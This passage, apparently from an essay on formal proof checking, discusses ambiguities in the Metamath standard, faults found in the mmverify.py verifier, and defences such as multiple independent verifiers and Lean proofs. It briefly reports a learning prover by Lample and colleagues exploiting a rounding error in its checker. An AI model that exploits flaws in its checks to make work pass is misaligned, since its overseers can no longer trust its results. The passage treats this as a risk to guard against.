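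Metamath has only one rule of inference, but its standard is evidently still ambiguous. It also needs rules about characters, comments, names and included files, and two programmers can read any of these differently. Ordinary users rarely encounter these ambiguities, which may be why the faults in mmverify.py went unnoticed. A prover that learns by trial and error might well exploit such faults, as Lample and colleagues' model exploited a rounding error. Checking its proofs with several independent verifiers would reduce this risk.

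The Lean proofs guard against the same danger in another way, but trusting a very small checker then requires trusting Lean's larger kernel. People must also judge whether the formal description matches the Metamath manual. Goertzel tried to look over the main theorems and thought they were "probably fine".
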